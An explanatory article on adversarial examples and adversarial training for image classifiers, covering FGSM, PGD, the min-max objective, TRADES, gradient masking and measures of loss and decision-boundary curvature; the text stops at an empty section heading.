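# Adversarial training and the linearisation of decision boundaries near natural data

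## Adversarial examples, input gradients and decision boundaries

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. Ordinary training adjusts a classifier until it labels a set of examples correctly. Adversarial training first changes each example slightly, in whatever way most increases the current classifier's error, and then trains on the changed version with the original label. The method responds to a weakness that researchers found in deep neural networks in 2013. A change too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate network misclassify an image, often with high confidence. An input changed in this way is called an adversarial example.

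Since 2018, several research groups have reported that adversarial training also changes a network's geometry. Near real images, the loss, a measure of the network's error, becomes closer to a linear function of the input, and the boundaries between classes become flatter. Some researchers attribute the network's protection against adversarial examples to this flatness, but training could produce both without the flatness causing the protection. How much flatness limits an attacker who follows the network's gradients is a separate question.

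### Scores, loss and the input gradient

Most of the experiments use one of three image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, including frogs, trucks and aeroplanes. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 training images. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, usually used with 1,000 classes.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, x. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1. The classifier turns x into ten scores, one for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

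The loss measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Training holds the images fixed and changes the network's weights θ to bring the loss down. An attacker does the reverse. As Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, put the problem, the attacker holds the weights fixed and looks for a perturbation δ that makes

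L(θ, x + δ, y)

as large as possible, with δ confined to some set of small changes. The loss as a function of the input, with the weights held fixed, is the loss surface.

Both searches rely on derivatives. The input gradient g is the derivative of the loss with respect to x. It has 3,072 entries, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as one colour value rises. Backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies the derivatives for training, supplies these as well at little cost. For a small enough δ,

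L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ,

where g·δ is the sum of the products of matching entries. How far from x this approximation stays good is the question on which the whole subject turns.

### Budgets, boundaries and distances

The perturbation budget ε defines how small a perturbation must be. It is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to each colour value, and under the ℓ2 norm it limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10, which is 8/255, or about 0.031, after rescaling to the range 0–1. The attacker can therefore change each of an image's 3,072 colour values by up to about three per cent of its range.

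The same ε allows much larger perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm than in the ℓ2 norm. For ε = 8/255, the ℓ∞ set is a box whose corners lie √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 from the centre in Euclidean distance. The ℓ2 ball of radius 8/255 fits inside that box and touches it only at the middle of each face. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, therefore means little unless the attack, the norm and the budget are stated. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. It classified 94.9% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% under a 20-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

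An attack succeeds when it moves the input across the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two classes have equal scores. For a linear model with two classes, let f(x) = w·x + b be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class. The boundary is the flat surface f(x) = 0. The shortest Euclidean path to it runs along w and has length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the length of w. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is |f(x)|/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

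Suppose, for example, that each of the 3,072 weights is 0.01 or −0.01 and that f(x) = 0.5. Then ‖w‖₂ is about 0.55 and ‖w‖₁ about 30.7, so the boundary is 0.90 away in Euclidean distance but only 0.016 away in the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ∞ distance is slightly more than 4/255, which is half the usual perturbation budget.

A linear model with more than two classes surrounds each input with several flat boundaries, one for each rival class. For such a model, *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced the widely used attack of that name, finds the smallest perturbation by projecting the input onto the nearest boundary. Deep networks have curved boundaries and no such formula, but the smallest ℓ2 perturbation still meets the boundary at a right angle. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) uses this property as a test and finds that perturbations from the original attack often fail it, so they reach the boundary but may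 not take the shortest route.

The loss surface and the decision boundary are different objects, and one can be flat where the other is curved, so measuring one gives only indirect evidence about the other. In logistic regression, for example, the boundary is flat because the score is linear in the input, but the loss is a curved function of that score.

### The discovery in deep networks

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites work from 2004 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that demonstrated them for the linear classifiers in spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first showed them in deep networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they used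 L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. They varied the weighting until they found a small change that produced the wrong label. The resulting photographs looked the same as the originals to a person, but the network classified them as ostriches.

Random noise did much less damage than the deliberate changes, so the networks were not equally sensitive to all disturbances. Adversarial examples made for one network also often fooled others with a different design or different training images. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in small "pockets" of the input space, which random sampling almost never hits. On this view, adversarial examples result from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

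### The fast gradient sign method

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the opposite explanation and, with it, an attack that needs a single gradient. The attack follows from pretending that the loss is exactly linear near x. The attacker then wants the largest possible value of

g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

with no δᵢ larger than ε in absolute value. The ℓ∞ limit applies to each entry separately, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. A term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full permitted size, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation is therefore

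δ = ε sign(g),

and it raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁. No other point in the box does better. (Under an ℓ2 budget the answer would be a step of length ε along g itself, with a gain of ε‖g‖₂.)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It gives the exact maximiser for a linear loss, but for a real network it assumes that the gradient at x still describes the loss at the far corner of the box. Belyaeva and colleagues advise against using FGSM for attack or defence because this assumption often fails. Projected gradient descent (PGD) relies on it much less because it takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

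FGSM is also exact for logistic regression, even though the loss is not linear. The loss always rises as the score of the correct class falls, so the perturbation that lowers this score most also raises the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25.

### The argument that networks are too linear

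The explanation behind the attack is a piece of arithmetic about high dimensions. In a linear model a perturbation δ moves the score by w·δ. If the attacker matches the sign of every weight, the score moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. For the CIFAR-10 image, with weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255,

0.01 × 8/255 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

Each colour value contributes about 0.0003, and together they can lower the probability of the correct class in a two-class model from 62% to 38%. With random signs, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the typical movement would be 0.01 × 8/255 × √3072, or about 0.017, which is some 55 times smaller. This difference explains why random noise has so little effect, without assuming that adversarial examples lie in pockets. The effect grows in proportion to n only if the weights keep their size as the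 number of inputs rises. If they shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the effect grows as √n.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are nearly linear because designers make them that way for ease of training. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a network of such units is piecewise linear. If the argument is right, an attack that takes little compute and works on a linear model should also work on a deep network. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a maxout network, which is also piecewise linear, misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples with an average confidence of 97.6%. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit along the FGSM direction, the class scores were conspicuously piecewise linear, and the network misclassified the digit over long unbroken stretches of the line.

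The hypothesis also offered an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, perturbing inputs in one direction will cause errors in all of them. To test this, the authors gave adversarial examples made for the maxout network to a linear softmax classifier and to a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near a learned centre. Where both models erred, the linear classifier chose the maxout network's wrong class 84.6% of the time and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time. These results fit the hypothesis, but the second figure is high enough to suggest that shared linear weights do not fully explain the agreement, and the authors left some of the shared mistakes unexplained.

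"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" concluded that networks are fragile because they are "too linear", and that more nonlinear models would resist adversarial examples better if anyone could train them. At least in principle, a deep network can keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different labels, which a shallow linear model cannot do.

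The success of FGSM is weaker support for the linearity hypothesis than it appears, because the sign of the gradient can point in a harmful direction even if the network's output bends considerably along it. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the hypothesis directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) by dividing the line from an image to its FGSM example into the pieces on which the network is exactly linear. The two ends lay in different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. They concluded that this falsified the hypothesis. However, the number of pieces does not measure how much the slope changes between them, and the network is still almost linear along the line if the slopes are nearly equal.

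Comparing attacks gives stronger evidence. If the loss were linear throughout the budget, no attack could do better than FGSM, however many steps it took. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. The loss of ordinary networks is therefore far from linear, even over half the usual budget.

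The same authors later argued that adversarial training makes the loss much more linear near the data, and that this linearity is the source of the robustness. This contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed fragility to too much linearity in an influential paper. Distinguishing how steep the loss is from how much it bends resolves much of the conflict, since εmn measures only steepness.

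### Kinds of attack, and gradients that mislead

Any claim about flatness and protection depends on attacks that may themselves fail, in ways that depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient. FGSM and PGD are normally white-box attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a different model and tries them on the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a substitute model using only the labels that MetaMind, a commercial service, returned for their queries. MetaMind's network then misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made on the substitute. A gradient-free attack also uses queries, but it searches for adversarial examples on the target itself, using the target's scores or only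 its final labels.

Gradient masking occurs when gradients mislead an attack even though adversarial examples still exist. One easy way to produce it is to multiply all of a network's scores by a million. This leaves every prediction and the decision boundary unchanged, but makes the probability of the predicted class almost exactly one. Around a correctly classified image, the loss and its gradient are then zero to within rounding error, so FGSM and PGD have no gradient to follow. The loss surface is flat near the image, but adversarial examples are as close as before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) catalogues defences whose design has a similar effect, for instance because they use randomness or steps with no usable derivative.

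A defence may be masking its gradients if an attack does better with less information about the network. *PDPGD* (2021) notes that gradient-free attacks often beat white-box ones when a defence hides its gradients. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially does not show this warning sign. Seven-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 50.0% when run on the network itself, but only to 64.2% when transferred from an independently trained copy. Passing this check does not rule out masking, because, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out, the attack that would expose it may not exist yet.

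## Adversarial training with projected gradient descent

The CIFAR-10 network in that comparison was trained with the method Mądry and colleagues proposed in 2017. Most later studies of flatness examine networks trained with this method or a close variant.

### The min-max objective

In place of the loss on each natural image, which ordinary training minimises, Mądry and colleagues minimised the largest loss that an attacker could produce from that image:

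min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of perturbations open to the attacker, here the ℓ∞ box set by the budget ε. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause on a single image with a perturbation from S. E averages these worst-case losses over images x and labels y, in practice over the training set. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses the weights that make this average smallest. Because the attacker chooses after the trainer, resisting a fixed list of perturbations is not enough. Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this form to Abraham Wald's work in statistics, which began in 1939.

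If the inner maximum of the cross-entropy on an image is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half for every δ in S, and no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. For a deep network, however, the loss is not a concave function of δ, and no practical method is sure to find its maximum over thousands of dimensions. An attack gives only a lower bound on this maximum, so surviving one does not guarantee that the network will withstand every attack within the budget.

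The adversarial training objective contains no term for curvature, so any flattening of the loss surface is a by-product of minimising the worst-case loss. A network can lower that loss by reducing its input gradient, the upward curvature of its loss surface, or its loss on the natural image.

### The algorithm

With PGD as the attack, training on one batch of images runs as follows.

1. Start each image at a random point in the box of half-width ε around it.
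2. Compute the input gradient at the current point, and move every colour value by a step size α in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry.
3. Project the result back onto the box. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this means resetting any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the perturbed images and their original labels, and take one ordinary training step.

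Steps 2 and 3 together are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where Π is the projection. The method has "descent" in its name because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Mądry and colleagues used the sign of the gradient, and not the gradient itself, because this makes the step size easier to choose. They ran PGD only once per image in each batch, since the image gets a new random start the next time training reaches it.

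An image with two pixels is enough to show the steps. Let ε = 0.1 and α = 0.06, and suppose that the loss near the image is

L = 1 + 2δ₁ + δ₂ − 30δ₁δ₂.

The input gradient is then (2 − 30δ₂, 1 − 30δ₁), so the best direction to move each pixel depends on the value of the other. At the natural image the loss is 1 and the gradient is (2, 1), so FGSM raises both pixels by 0.1. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.3, but the true loss is 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 1.0, so the attack does not increase the loss.

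PGD now starts at the random point δ = (0.02, −0.03), where the loss is 1.03 and the gradient is (2.9, 0.4). Both gradient entries are positive, so both pixels rise by 0.06, to (0.08, 0.03). This point is inside the box and needs no projection. The loss there is 1.12 and the gradient is (1.1, −1.4), so the second pixel now falls. The second step leads outside the box, to (0.14, −0.03), and projection brings the point back to (0.10, −0.03), where the loss is 1.26. Two more steps reach the corner (0.10, −0.10), where the loss is 1.4, the highest value in the box.

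The opposite corner, (−0.10, 0.10), is a local maximum with a loss of 1.2. A run that starts close to it will end there and miss the corner with the higher loss.

### Why the weight update can ignore the attacker's response

Step 5 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this shortcut is exact. Write φ(θ) for the largest loss over S on one image. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, that the loss is differentiable in θ, and that its weight gradient varies continuously with both θ and δ. If a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

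∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

In the two-pixel example, the worst perturbation is the corner (0.10, −0.10). A slight change in the weights would slightly alter the coefficients 2, 1 and 30, but the same corner would still be the worst. The worst-case loss therefore equals the loss at that corner for all nearby weights, so the two losses have the same gradient.

If several perturbations tie for the maximum, the worst-case loss φ may have no gradient. Its rate of change in a direction h is then the largest value of h·∇θL among the tied perturbations. In a corollary for this case, Mądry and colleagues concluded that a step against ∇θL at any one of the tied perturbations lowers φ, provided that gradient is not zero. They set h equal to the gradient at one of these perturbations and showed that φ rises along h at a rate of at least ‖h‖². They inferred that φ must fall along −h, which would follow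 if φ were differentiable, but with ties φ can rise in both directions.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary. Cevher, one of those colleagues, gives a one-line version in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so a descent step of any size makes θ negative and increases |θ|.

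As a remedy, Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that this method collects several adversarial examples for the same inputs and uses all of them to approximate the direction in which the worst-case loss falls fastest. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that it increased robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations. PGD training still did better on the usual networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and the researchers could not explain why. The flaw in the corollary is therefore real, but its practical effect is unclear. Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near-ties may be common, and an update that lowers the loss at one perturbation can then leave another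 just as harmful.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that two other assumptions of the theorem fail for real networks. First, ReLUs and max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of a group of values, put kinks in the loss, so its gradient is not continuous. They argued that the kinks take up no volume and that training should never land exactly on one. Second, PGD finds local maxima, which may not be global. To address this, they shrank S to a region where the local maximum is also the global one and applied the theorem there. The result is weaker because it shows progress only against an attacker confined to that region.

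A poor solution to the inner maximisation can also stop training altogether. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a toy problem in which the attacker maximises max(x′, 0)² for x′ between −1 and 1. The maximum is at x′ = 1, but the function is flat for negative x′, so a gradient search that starts there does not move. The weight gradient there is also zero, so the weights do not change.

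The loss on adversarial examples fell steadily while Mądry and colleagues trained their networks, which is good evidence that the approximate gradients are useful. However, they measured the loss with PGD, so it covers only the perturbations that PGD can find. No theorem guarantees that alternating between attack and update converges. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2023) that it may never converge, even for a linear classifier, when attacker and classifier take turns making the best reply to each other. Practical training changes the weights only slightly at each turn, so it may behave better than this model.

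### Restarts and the universal first-order adversary

The two-pixel loss has two local maxima, but the loss of a network with 3,072 inputs could have an enormous number, some far higher than those PGD usually finds. To check for these, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. They ran PGD on each image from 100,000 random points in the box until the loss stopped rising, using both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

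For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers, and they were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box (a Euclidean distance of about 1.4 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255), and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. The loss dipped midway along the straight line between two end points but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

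If the loss were exactly linear across the box and no gradient entry were zero, the FGSM corner would be the only maximum, and every run would reach or approach it. The end points are scattered, which rules out exact linearity. The loss could still be nearly linear if many gradient entries are close to zero, because slight curvature is then enough to change their signs.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" conjectures from the narrow range of losses that PGD is a universal first-order adversary, meaning that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much worse perturbations than PGD. A network that resists PGD would then resist all such attacks. The paper compares this idea to cryptography, which protects against opponents with limited computing time rather than every conceivable opponent. It also accepts that isolated maxima with much higher loss might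 exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

The group tested the conjecture publicly by releasing trained networks and inviting attacks. In the *mnist challenge* (2017), accuracy was 92.52% under one run of 100-step PGD, 89.62% with 50 restarts and 88.00% under the best attack submitted before the challenge closed in 2022. Nearly four years of new attacks thus lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points beyond PGD with restarts, less than the restarts had lowered it beyond a single run. In the *cifar10 challenge* (2017), accuracy was 47.04% under 20-step PGD, 45.21% with ten restarts and 44.71% under the best attack submitted by August 2018. The conjecture held up well for these networks and the ℓ∞ norm. Restarts help even though the runs end with similar losses, because an image counts as misclassified if any run crosses the decision boundary.

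Cevher objects to maximising cross-entropy, as PGD does. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, up to a constant factor, so lowering it is a sound way to train, but an attack can raise it without causing an error. Suppose that one perturbation gives three classes the probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with the correct class first, and another gives them 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Cross-entropy is higher for the first perturbation (0.92 against 0.80), yet only the second produces a mistake. Cevher instead proposes maximising the score of each wrong class minus the score of the correct class, then keeping the most successful result. On the MNIST leaderboard, an attack of this kind reached 88.85%, slightly better than PGD with 50 restarts. Replacing cross-entropy with a score difference without choosing the target class gave slightly weaker attacks in both challenges.

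The conjecture held up much less well when the norm changed. Mądry and colleagues had trained the MNIST network against ℓ∞ perturbations, and PGD found hardly any ℓ2 adversarial examples for it even at a budget of 4.5, which is enough to change the digit that a person sees. In the final version of their paper, they report that the network was far more fragile against an attack that used only its decisions. They suspect gradient masking. The network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter, followed by a ReLU, sets every pixel below a threshold to zero, and the gradient vanishes for those pixels. They also built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled that network on every test image, so thresholding alone does not explain the ℓ∞ robustness.

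### Results and the effect of network size

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. It classified 98.8% of natural test images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack, 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. After ordinary training, the same network scored 99.2% on natural images and 6.4% under FGSM.

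For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, both on the 0–255 scale. They trained a residual network, a standard design in which shortcuts carry signals past groups of layers, and a version of it with layers ten times as wide. The training loss in the table is each network's average cross-entropy on its training images, including any perturbations added during training.

| Network and training | Natural images | FGSM | 20-step PGD | Training loss |
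|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.022 |

The wide network's 45.8% was a large advance in 2017, though several entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, have since come close to 70%. Adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on natural images by eight percentage points. Training on FGSM examples at the same budget gave no robustness to PGD.

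Switching from FGSM to PGD lowers the ordinary wide network's accuracy by 29 points, about nine tenths of its accuracy under FGSM. The same switch lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by ten points, less than a fifth. The two attacks would be equally strong if the loss were linear, so the smaller drop is an early, indirect sign that adversarial training brought the loss closer to linear without making it fully linear.

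The wide network fit adversarial examples much better than the smaller one. Its cross-entropy of 0.022 corresponds to a typical probability of 98% for the correct class, compared with 33% for the smaller network's 1.11. The wide network had thus almost solved the min-max problem on its training images, at least against the attack used in training. PGD still made it misclassify more than half of the test images, so most of its remaining error came from a failure to generalise to new images.

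On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks learned to classify natural digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. The authors' explanation is that robust classification needs a more complicated decision boundary. This is hard to reconcile with the later finding that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter near the data. The capacity experiments do not resolve the conflict because they measured accuracy and loss, not the shape of any boundary.

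### TRADES

The best-known variant of the method treats accuracy and robustness as separate goals. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts. The natural error is the share that the model misclassifies without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lies within ε of the decision boundary.

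A toy example shows that natural accuracy and robustness can conflict. The interval from 0 to 1 is divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that gives every point the same label has 50% error with or without an attack, so it is less accurate but more robust.

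The training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ].

Here f(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities and x′ is any input within the budget. The first term is the ordinary loss on the natural image. The second compares the network's outputs on the natural and perturbed images, and does not involve the label. As *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes, implementations usually measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two probability distributions are equal.

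The second term in TRADES penalises any change in the output within the perturbation budget, whether the change is linear or curved. A steep linear function would therefore incur a large penalty despite having no curvature. TRADES does not penalise nonlinearity any more directly than the original objective does.

The attack is again PGD, but Zhang and colleagues start it from the natural image plus a tiny amount of random noise. At the natural image itself, the two outputs are identical, so the second term is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and PGD could not leave that point.

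The factor 1/λ sets the balance between the terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on natural images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%, while robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. With a wide network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% on natural images and 56.6% under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. With 1/λ = 1, TRADES scored 88.6% and 49.1%, slightly better than that network on both measures. Running the attack on the more robust TRADES network for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered its accuracy only to 56.4%, so the gain did not come from stopping the attack early.

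### The cost in backward passes

Each PGD step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the input gradient. The weight update needs one more of each. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a batch with T steps takes T + 1 pairs of passes, while ordinary training takes one. The seven-step recipe therefore takes eight pairs, and training the wide CIFAR-10 network with it took about four days on one Titan X graphics processor, according to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019). Running the trained network takes no more computation than before.

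Counting pairs of forward and backward passes somewhat overstates the compute required, because the attack needs no weight gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes in ordinary training, but only as much as one during the attack. An ordinary update then takes the equivalent of three forward passes, and an update with ten-step TRADES takes about 27, or nine times as much. By the same count, the seven-step recipe takes 14 for the attack and three for the update, slightly less than six times the ordinary amount.

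Nearly all of the extra computation goes into the search for perturbations, so attempts to save time shorten or replace that search. *Adversarial Training for Free!* obtains the input gradient from the same backward pass as the weight gradient, and trains on each batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the search with a penalty on the network's response in a fixed set of sensitive directions, which it calculates from the pattern of active units. The approach that takes the least computation is to return to a single gradient step, which approximates PGD accurately only where the loss is close to linear across the perturbation budget.

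## Measures of local linearity and the bounds that tie them to robustness

Research on adversarial training uses four main measures of how closely a classifier follows its linear approximation. Three describe the loss around an image, and the fourth describes the decision boundary. Training can make a classifier more linear by one measure but not by another, so the claim that it made a network "more linear" is incomplete without the measure used.

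### Measuring the loss around an image

The input Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along perpendicular directions (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). If the loss is quadratic, a step of length t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by ½λt² more than the input gradient predicts. For example, if λ is 24 and t is 0.1, the difference is 0.12. If λ is negative, the loss curves downwards and ends up below the prediction.

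The full matrix has more than nine million entries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid computing it, because its product with a direction z needs only two gradients:

Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h.

The number h sets the distance between the two points. An iterative algorithm can find the largest eigenvalues from a series of such products.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the error of the linear prediction itself. Their local linearity error is the largest gap, anywhere in the perturbation budget, between the true loss and its first-order prediction:

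γ(ε, x) = max over δ in S of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ |.

Like the loss, γ has no upper limit. Computing it requires finding a maximum, which is hard in the same way as finding the worst adversarial example. Qin and colleagues search with 50 steps of PGD, so their estimates of γ can be too low but not too high.

Gradient alignment compares directions instead of losses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, draw a random point x + η from the ℓ∞ box around each image and average the cosine of the angle between the two input gradients:

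E[ cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) ].

The measure is 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the box, and about 0 if gradients at different points are nearly perpendicular. It needs no search, but random points can miss curvature that an attacker would find. With ε = 8/255, a random point is about 1.0 from the centre of the box in Euclidean distance, but typically only 0.018 from it along any one fixed direction. Strong curvature in a single direction may therefore hardly change the gradient at random points. In practice the measure seems to work better than this suggests, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it correlated very closely with the cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations in all their experiments.

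Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies γ and every eigenvalue of H by ten, but leaves gradient alignment unchanged. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, object to Hessian-based measures because they depend on scale in this way. Robust models have small input gradients, which by itself tends to make the Hessian small, so the eigenvalues may drop only because the loss has become less steep. They propose dividing the largest absolute eigenvalue by the length of the gradient. This normalised curvature can be equally low for a steep model that is easy to fool and for a gently sloping model that is robust.

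### Measuring the decision boundary

Let F(x) be the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, so that F = 0 on the boundary between them. The gradient ∇F is perpendicular to the boundary at every point. To see how the boundary bends at a point z, take a step of length t along a unit vector v in the tangent plane. Then return to the boundary with a step of length s along ∇F, which points towards the side of the correct class. To second order,

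s‖∇F‖ + ½t² vᵀH_F v = 0,

where H_F is the Hessian of F with respect to the input. The return step is therefore s = ½κt², with

κ = −vᵀH_F v / ‖∇F‖.

This κ is the boundary's curvature in the direction v. The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of the shape operator, which is H_F restricted to the tangent plane, negated and divided by the gradient's length. For CIFAR-10 images, the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one fewer than the number of inputs. If the boundary were a sphere of radius r centred on the image, they would all equal 1/r.

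*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) uses this sign convention, in which positive curvature means that the boundary bends towards the image. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) gives the formula without the minus sign. Swapping the two classes also reverses the sign, so readers need to know the convention to interpret a reported sign.

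To restrict the Hessian to the tangent plane, one multiplies it on both sides by the projection P = I − nnᵀ, where n is the gradient scaled to length 1. Fawzi and colleagues print P with the unscaled gradient, which gives a projection only if the gradient already has length 1. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) uses the scaled version to study networks with random weights. Paiton and colleagues tested both formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known, and concluded that both were wrong. But for the scaled version, every average error they report equals 1/(Dr), where D is the number of dimensions and r is the radius. Including one extra eigenvalue of zero, along the normal direction, produces this error. Once that eigenvalue is dropped, the formula of Poole and colleagues is correct.

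Researchers usually measure these curvatures at the boundary point nearest to the image, which they locate with an attack. If the attack finds a more distant point, the curvatures describe a different part of the boundary. At the true nearest point, at distance d, no principal curvature can exceed 1/d, because otherwise the boundary would pass within d of the image.

### A flat boundary with a curved loss

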